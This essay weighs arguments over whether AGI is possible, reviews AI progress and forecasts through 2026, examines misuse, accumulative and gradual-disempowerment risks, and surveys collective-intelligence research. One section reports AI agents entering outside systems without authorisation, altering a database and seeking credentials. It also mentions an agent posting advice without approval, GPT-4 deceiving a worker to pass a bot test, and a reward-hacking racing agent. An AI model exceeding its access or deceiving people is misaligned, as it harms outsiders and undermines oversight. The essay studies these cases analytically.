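The existence of brains shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that engineers could find a program that has it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought may be a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-level intelligence could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could produce one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

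They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something that a person did in it. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which gives the probability of each pair. She must find a program, no longer than some limit $K$, that acts like a human more often than guesswork would. In simplified notation, the condition is

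$$p \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $p$ is the probability that the program does something a human might do, in a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$.
- $b$ is the number of possible behaviours, and $h$ is the number of them that a human might show in a given situation.
- $h/b$ is therefore the probability that a random guess would look human.
- $n$ is the length of a situation when it is written as a string of zeros and ones. A larger $n$ allows more complex situations.
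- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It can shrink as $n$ grows, but not faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed number $d$.

The bar is very low, because a program only has to beat random guessing by a small margin. Suppose that there are 16 possible behaviours in every situation and that a human might show any of 4. A random guess then looks human 25% of the time. If the situations are 100 bits long and the margin is $1/n^2$, a program passes with a score of 25.01%. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability.

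Her data also contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers, who train their systems on text and pictures from the internet, must face a problem at least as hard as hers.

A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. When $n$ is 100, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take a computer about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

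Van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that Ingenia has no tractable method. The solver receives samples, each made up of a string $x$ and a single bit $y$, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so a fast solution would also provide fast solutions to a huge number of other problems for which nobody has found one.

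1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give it the samples from the puzzle, with $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it does not, there is very probably no perfect program.
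5. Ingenia's method has now solved the puzzle quickly. But the puzzle has no fast solution, so she cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They think building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

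In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in step 2. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in the puzzle can come from almost any source that a computer can imitate quickly, including the output of a cryptographic function that scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on these samples, so there is no contradiction.

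The proof works if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every such source. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum difficulty for the real task, because van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's problem easier by giving her perfect data but harder by requiring her method to work on arbitrary data.

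Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about human beings, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The same steps would then "prove" that no machine could learn to classify the photographs, which machines have done successfully since 2012. They would also "prove" that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

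Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly follow the rules when they play chess and a grammar when they write sentences. A learning method that suits this structure might succeed where a blind search would take too long. Convolutional networks, a kind of neural network, learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images.

A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, even one that scrambles data, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people would have to write down the steps, and a machine that saw them might learn them easily. Without the steps, the task would be like predicting a coded message without the key, and failing at it would hardly show that a machine lacked human intelligence.

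Guerzhoy's objection shows that the proof fails, though he does not claim that AGI is feasible. There may be no learning method that suits human behaviour well enough, or people may never find one. Even a corrected proof would apply only to *human-like* behaviour, and a machine does not have to act like a person to achieve its goals. For example, a Go program would fail Ingenia's test if it beat everyone with moves no human would consider.

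Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of theorems about what AI cannot do and found that some were too specific, or rested on hidden assumptions that limited their use. They started from the assumption that intelligent, goal-achieving behaviour is computable.

### Is any intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes LeCun's thought experiment for this claim. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that permanently rearranged the fibres at random. The same information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The human visual system works because it is specialised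 for images in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring points. LeCun says people think they are general because they cannot imagine the tasks that are beyond them.

The AI researcher François Chollet gives more everyday examples. People are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads and at thinking in four dimensions. They are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of towns, but at finding the longest, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest town next. Mathematics also rules out complete generality. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all methods perform equally well on average across every conceivable problem.

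Chollet thinks that generality is a spectrum and that people are general within the range of human experience, not that the idea of general intelligence is empty. This seems the better conclusion, because intelligence can be general without being unlimited, just as a person can be strong without being able to lift a house.

Yampolskiy agrees that humans are not fully general, but he reserves the term AGI for an agent that can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans do not meet this definition, because existing programs can do things that people apparently cannot learn, such as telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, or recovering a password from the sound of typing. It follows from his definition that an AGI would be a superintelligence, so the two would arrive at the same time.

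That result follows from the definition and has no bearing on how fast machines will improve. On the more common definition, an AGI only has to do roughly what people can do, so the limits of human ability don't count against it. LeCun himself allows that human-level AI may be possible. His point about specialisation is a good reason to choose words carefully, but a lack of true generality would not make a machine safer if it had the same specialisations as a human and much greater speed. Yampolskiy adds that an AI would only have to be better than humans in a few strategic domains to be dangerous.

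### Present methods and the state of AI in late 2026

Someone can firmly believe that AGI is possible and still think that today's research is not leading to it, as Deutsch does. In a talk titled *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he called AGI inevitable but saw no sign that it was imminent, and said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. LeCun has similar doubts about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026).

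If they are right, people will have more time to prepare, though nobody can say how much. Bengio does not think this justifies waiting. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, he and most other researchers expected its abilities to be decades away. He also notes that nobody can rule out a modest addition to present methods being enough, and that laws and treaties can take decades to put in place.

Recent tests show very fast progress, though the results are harder to interpret than they first appear. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best AI systems scored about half a percent. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name had reached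 30%.

The foundation then published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models. But people deploy models with software like the second harness, so the higher score may be a better guide to what a finished system could do.

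The research organisation METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and METR warned that it cannot reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon would not necessarily be able to replace an employee for two working days, since it would fail half of the tasks of that length.

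These results have led to a dispute over whether AGI has already arrived. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in an article titled *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). The participants could agree on every score and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. A near-perfect result on unfamiliar games is good evidence of flexible problem-solving, but weak evidence about whether a system can do most paid work, which was the standard in OpenAI's charter.

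Forecasts also depend heavily on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), uses a demanding definition under which an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus, whose question sets a different standard, listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system.

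The panel answered in April and May, before ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped in the summer, and the institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Multiplying the experts' figures gives very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century must also cover wars, bans and slow research, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AGI is impossible.

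## Would AI be dangerous without general intelligence?

If AGI never arrives, because it is impossible or because people never discover how to build it, Good's argument fails, but Carlsmith's could still hold. Other arguments do not require a machine that seeks power. People might use AI to do harm on purpose, many small AI failures might add up to a collapse, or people might lose their influence as AI takes over their work.

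Any of these could be terrible, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if people could not recover from it. Most of the disagreement is about whether they could.

### Deliberate misuse

A person who misuses AI supplies the goal, so this argument does not depend on the orthogonality thesis or on instrumental convergence. It has five steps.

1. Someone wants to kill or injure a great many people.
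2. They lack the skill to do it, and an AI system provides that skill.
3. They turn this help into a working weapon or attack.
4. Vaccines, quarantines, computer security and other defences fail to contain the damage.
5. The survivors, if there are any, never recover.

An AI system only has to be expert in one field to be dangerous, and it does not have to discover anything new. Suppose one person in a million would start a pandemic if they knew how. If 30,000 people know how, the expected number of attackers is 0.03, but if AI taught 30 million people how, the expected number would be 30.

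It is not clear that AI can pass on laboratory skills in this way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

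This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped a good deal or slightly hindered, but it probably did not make these novices many times more likely to succeed.

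The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and never had to join the separate tasks into one complete process. But they were beginners using models that are now more than a year old. A trained biologist with a newer model might gain much more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

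An AI agent can carry out the steps of a computer attack itself, which avoids the difficulty of laboratory work. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports a claim by the security start-up Cathedral that AI agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than half a day. Anthropic confirmed limited access. An attacker with similar tools could seriously damage a hospital or a power company, although staff could usually repair the damage afterwards.

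The weakest step for both kinds of misuse is the last one, killing everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, describes how he and two colleagues examined whether AI could do this through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

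Vermeer's team thought that a combination of engineered diseases, or the mass production of certain greenhouse gases, could come close to killing everyone. But to cause extinction, an AI system would need four things: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. A human attacker could supply the aim. The other three require much broader abilities than expertise in biology or hacking.

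*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods that Vermeer's team considered. The objection is fair if the AI is a superintelligence that can invent its own methods, but much weaker if AI never becomes general. A more serious limitation of the team's study is that it counted only extinction. The team did not ask whether a few hundred thousand survivors would ever regain what humanity had lost. If they never did, misuse could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone.

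### Harm that builds up

In the scenarios discussed so far, one attack causes most of the damage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls such sudden catastrophes "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones. She argues that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until one further shock caused an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually small emissions add up to a large effect.

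Her main example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The catastrophe then unfolds as follows.

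1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents.
2. Financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. People riot, and because they no longer trust the news or one another, efforts to restore order fail.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions become less familiar.
5. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

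No single system in this story is an existential threat, and Kasirzadeh says her argument applies to narrow systems with extreme abilities as well as to AGI. But the lost jobs in her story have no replacements partly because AI systems maintain and improve themselves and do creative work, which is a broad set of abilities. Someone who expects AI to stay narrow could still accept the story's propaganda, surveillance and cyberattacks, but would have to expect less unemployment.

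Small failures of this kind already happen. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes an agent that posted inaccurate technical advice on an internal forum without approval from the employee using it. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they were not supposed to see. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and blamed the employee for not checking. Amazon's cloud service had at least two outages in 2025 after its AI coding tool made faulty changes, and Amazon's managers then promised closer oversight of such changes.

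Both companies fixed the immediate problem, but whether harm accumulates depends on how well such repairs keep pace with failures. Suppose a society collapses when damage reaches 100 points, and new AI failures add 5 points every year. If people repair half of the damage each year before the next failures arrive, the total will never exceed 10 points. If they repair only 4% of it, the same failures will push the total past 100 in the fortieth year.

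Kasirzadeh expects society to become less able to repair damage as it grows. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and other writers on gradual catastrophe consider feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow the damage, such as people organising, protesting and demanding new laws when they see trouble coming. This criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries. But she gives little reason to expect those recoveries to be too small to prevent catastrophe.

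She also considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. These connections explain why a crisis could spread quickly, but not why it would be permanent. They also help people recover, since countries can share vaccines, food and engineers. The move from a worldwide collapse to an irreversible one is therefore the weakest step in her argument.

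### Loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People steer them with votes and purchases, but these systems also have to meet human needs because they cannot run without human work.
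2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more of this work. Companies and countries that refuse to use it lose out to those that do.
3. As their work becomes less necessary, people have less to bargain with, and the systems drift away from what they want.
4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying against limits to automation.
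5. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Wages make up about 60% of the United States economy, and household spending about 70%. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If most wages disappeared, human customers would matter less, and companies might make more money by selling what other companies' AI systems need.

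States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, and their soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil already need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated security forces might not need its citizens for money or protection.

Harmful ideas in a culture are limited by their need for living followers. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it usually disappears with them. If machines could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive however much it harmed people.

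Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks, much as some Indigenous cultures in North America are flourishing artistically but remain marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A basic income might meet those needs, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

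This argument requires less of any one machine than Carlsmith's does, because no system has to seek power or understand strategy, but it requires more of AI as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will compete successfully with people in "almost all societal functions". A single AGI could do this, but so could many specialised systems that together covered the same work, an arrangement known as patchwork AGI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explicitly places gradual disempowerment after the arrival of AGI.

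People might lose much of their bargaining power before AI could do everything. In a simple economic model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, as AI makes the remaining human workers more productive, and then collapse before automation is complete. But Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually take over every task. If important kinds of work always needed people, those people would keep some bargaining power because they could refuse to do it.

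Even near-total automation would not be enough for an existential catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Jedlička doubts that people would let this happen. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies fight over new technology and sometimes change its direction.

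Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect competition to defeat it. *Policy myopia* adds that people who stop making decisions also lose the ability to make them, so a society that waited too long might be unable to take control again. Jedlička is right that opposition is likely, but it would probably have to succeed before automation removed people's power to resist. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and an army can refuse to fire on protesters only while it consists of people.

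There is little direct evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines chatbot use for cases where people come away with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. It does not treat every case of following a chatbot's advice as a loss of power, and it describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than these effects. The effects could still contribute to a wider loss of influence if companies that relied on them outcompeted companies that did not.

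### AI agents in other people's systems

AI agents entered computer systems without permission several times in 2026. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but single agents did similar things.

- An OpenAI agent got past the controls on a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found.
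- In September, Anthropic announced a fourth case in which one of its models had accessed an outside organisation's systems without authorisation, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that the first three cases happened during cybersecurity tests.
- Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, adds that agents in training or evaluation accessed a research organisation's private data and altered another organisation's database.
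- Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain credentials for its cloud computing service. Related attacks did obtain credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

If a person directed the agent that targeted Perplexity, that case was ordinary misuse. The cases from training and evaluation are more informative about AI itself, because the developers were not trying to attack outsiders. These cases show that an agent can cross a boundary its developers wanted it to respect, and can harm people who never agreed to use it. This is a problem whether or not these models count as AGI.

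These cases are much weaker evidence about extinction. An agent that can get into a database cannot necessarily control a power grid, and the reports do not describe agents gaining lasting control of the systems they entered or preventing people from shutting them out. The cases also do not show what narrow AI can do, because the models from OpenAI and Anthropic are general-purpose systems that also write essays and answer medical questions. They are evidence about AI that is already fairly general, even if it falls short of AGI.

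### Could people always recover?

Sceptics argue that AI without broad strategic ability can do only limited damage. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that narrow systems can pursue the wrong goal, such as a program that learned to collect points in a racing game by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. But it says such failures stay within one domain and are "limited in scope", even when the consequences are dire. A general system could respond to attempts to stop it, whereas a narrow one would keep making the same mistake until someone switched it off.

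This is a good reason to think that people could recover from most accidents, but it works less well for some of the article's own examples. Brookings also counts GPT-4 as narrow, although the model pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to help it past a test designed to keep machines out. A system that can use language well enough to deceive people is not confined to one domain the way a racing program is.

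How far a failure spreads also depends on what people have connected the system to. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, but they accept that AI in an automated nuclear weapons system could accidentally kill millions. They think a flawed and rather unintelligent system would be more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. People would already have given such a system the weapons, so it would not need cunning to gain power.

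Richards and colleagues still expect people to have many chances to step in. AI depends on humans to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop working. AI could operate without people only in a fully automated economy, and Richards and colleagues argue that each major step towards one would give people a chance to change course.

Their argument is a strong reply to worries about a sudden attack by AI. It is a weaker reply to worries about gradual disempowerment, because the steps towards a fully automated economy are what concern Kulveit and colleagues. Each step could be profitable and popular, so people might have every opportunity to stop and still choose not to.

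Without AGI, the case for mass harm from AI remains strong, but the case for existential catastrophe is much weaker. The table lists the main arguments, roughly ordered by how much generality they require.

| Risk argument | What AI must be able to do | Generality required | What remains if AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident with automated weapons | Control weapons that people have connected to it | Almost none | A risk of mass death, probably with survivors |
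| Misuse in biology or hacking | Give expert help, or act, in one field | Low | A risk of mass harm; extinction would need much broader abilities |
| Accumulative risk | Do many separate jobs, with a different system for each | Low for each system | A risk of collapse, with permanence still in doubt |
| Power-seeking (Carlsmith) | Plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some strategic tasks | Moderate | Most of the argument, if AI gains these abilities without the rest |
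| Gradual disempowerment | Replace people in almost every social role | High for AI as a whole, but not for any one system | The full argument only if specialised systems can cover nearly all human work together |
| Intelligence explosion (Good and Chalmers) | Match people generally, including at designing machines | High | Only Chalmers's version based on a narrower ability that improves itself |

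## What can groups of people do that individuals cannot?

People who cite companies and states as examples of superhuman intelligence rely on the claim that many people together can do what none of them could do alone. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as building an airliner. But a group can succeed at such tasks because it has more labour, not because it is more intelligent, and it is much easier for a group to outperform its average member than its best one.

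Researchers call a group's ability to solve problems together "collective intelligence". *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes two main fields of experiments on it, one on crowds whose separate judgements are combined and the other on groups that work on a problem together. Anthropologists study a slower process, in which people build on what earlier generations learned.

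### Adding up separate judgements

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters make their mistakes independently. The majority in a group of three or more voters is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

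Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, which is only a small gain. With 101 voters, at least 51 must be right, and the probability of that is

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

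Here $k$ is the number of voters who are right, $\binom{101}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose them, and the remaining terms give the probability that exactly those voters are right. On average, about 61 of the 101 voters will be right. That number typically varies by about 5 from one vote to the next, so it rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority. A majority vote among 101 mediocre judges can therefore be as accurate as one excellent judge.

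By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than the individual voters when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

The gain also depends on the voters' errors being independent. If all 101 voters repeat the view of one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. More often, voters share only some of their errors. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each voter has a 30% chance of getting those questions right and a 67.5% chance on the others. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right only 80% of the time. A million voters would do no better, because the same questions would mislead most of them.

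Averaging numerical guesses works in a similar way. Errors cancel only when some guesses are too high and others are too low. If an ox weighs 1,000 pounds and three people guess 900, 1,050 and 1,110, their average is 1,020, which is closer than any of the guesses. If they guess 1,050, 1,100 and 1,150, the average is 1,100, which is twice as far off as the best guess.

*Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) opens with the claim that the average judgement of a large crowd is consistently better than the best individual response. This is too strong, since it fails whenever the crowd shares a bias. As its title suggests, the paper is about how people who expect a personal reward may move towards the opinions of others, which reduces the variety that made the group's average accurate.

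Voting and averaging also need someone to supply the options. A crowd might choose correctly between two vaccines by voting, but it can't design a vaccine that way. Researchers can only find out whether groups can create good answers by letting the members work together.

### A general factor in group performance

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this pattern with one number per person, called the general factor or *g*, which typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in test scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

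Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means two scores do not rise or fall together, and 1 means they do so perfectly.) One factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next largest accounted for 18%. In the second study, which had 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%.

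Each group also did a more complex task that did not count towards its *c* score. Groups in the first study played checkers against a computer, and groups in the second designed a building. The correlation between *c* and performance was 0.52 for checkers and 0.28 for the design. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in performance between groups that *c* could predict, about 27% for checkers and 8% for the design.

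The intelligence of the members seemed to matter little. Across both studies, *c* had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence score and 0.19 with the highest score in the group. It was more closely related to how evenly the members shared the conversation and how well they judged emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The last finding needs some caution, because *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research in which so many ordinary adults scored near the top of the eyes test that it could not distinguish well between them.

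Bates and Gupta (2016) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. In their view, a group's collective intelligence (*c*) mostly reflects its members' general intelligence (*g*).

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that there was much of a general factor to explain. They re-examined six published samples and found that it accounted for little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had not tried. If nine groups have unrelated scores on two tasks and a tenth gives up on both, the tenth group's low scores are enough to create a positive correlation. Hunt (2017), in *We need to reconsider how we work as a team*, gives an example from the data, in which at least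 one group scored zero when given ten minutes to list uses for a brick, practical or not.

According to Hunt, Credé also pointed out that a team can score consistently even if its members barely interact. Each person may work alone, and the team's result then mostly reflects the average of their separate efforts. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data did not support the idea that effort and ability had inflated the correlations, though they agreed that researchers needed better measures.

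Pooling the studies has not settled whether groups have a general factor of collective intelligence. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' individual skill did. But Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent check.

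*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed much of the same research and found that every attempt to reproduce *c* by Woolley or her co-authors had succeeded, while all other attempts had failed partly or completely. Across eight samples with 857 groups, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.40. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06 in the five samples that measured it. Yet Rowe and colleagues also cite three earlier and broader reviews, which together found a correlation of 0.28 between average IQ and group performance. About 80% of the studies they examined were too small to detect such effects reliably.

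Some of the factor's defenders have since changed the model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley analysed the same number of people and groups as the 2021 paper, and they now favour a hierarchical model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

Groups that are good at one laboratory task are probably somewhat better than other groups at similar tasks. It is much less clear that this ability belongs to the group rather than to its members. The ability is evidence that general intelligence can exist outside a single mind only if it belongs to the group.

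Even a perfectly reliable *c* factor would not show that groups are more intelligent than individuals, because it describes only how groups compare with one another. Suppose three groups score 40, 50 and 60 on one task and 42, 52 and 62 on another. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation between the groups. But if the best member of each group would have scored 70 on both tasks alone, every group did worse than its best member. In the same way, the *g* factor describes how people compare with one another, so it cannot show whether people are more intelligent than crows.

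### Beating the best member

Researchers say a group shows *weak synergy* if it does better than its average member, and *strong synergy* if it does better than its best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* reports both comparisons for 79 groups of about four people. The groups beat their average member by 9.8 points and their best member, who typically scored 51, by 0.01 points.

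Results varied widely around that near-zero average. The standard deviation was 9.6 points, so many groups did much better than their best member and many did much worse. Strong synergy does happen, but a manager who could identify the best person in advance would have done about as well, on average, by asking that person to work alone.

The best-known contest between a crowd and an individual took place in 1999, when Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against the rest of the world. Microsoft hosted the game online, and anyone could vote on the World's moves. Each side had 24 hours per move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Four strong young players recommended moves, and thousands of amateurs discussed them on a forum, often with the help of chess programs. The game lasted four months, and Kasparov won after 62 moves.

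The World played far better than its typical voter could have, and Kasparov said that he had never put so much effort into a game, but the 50,000 people on the World's side still could not beat him. Size was not the only difference between the sides, since the World had professional advice and computers, and Kasparov could read its discussion. The result shows only that a very large group can fall short of the best individual at a task. It does not show that the World did worse than its own best player, because Kasparov was not a member of the group.

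A classification by the psychologist Ivan Steiner helps to explain why. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), he described a group's actual performance as its potential minus what it loses through poor coordination and lack of effort. The potential depends on how the task combines the members' contributions.

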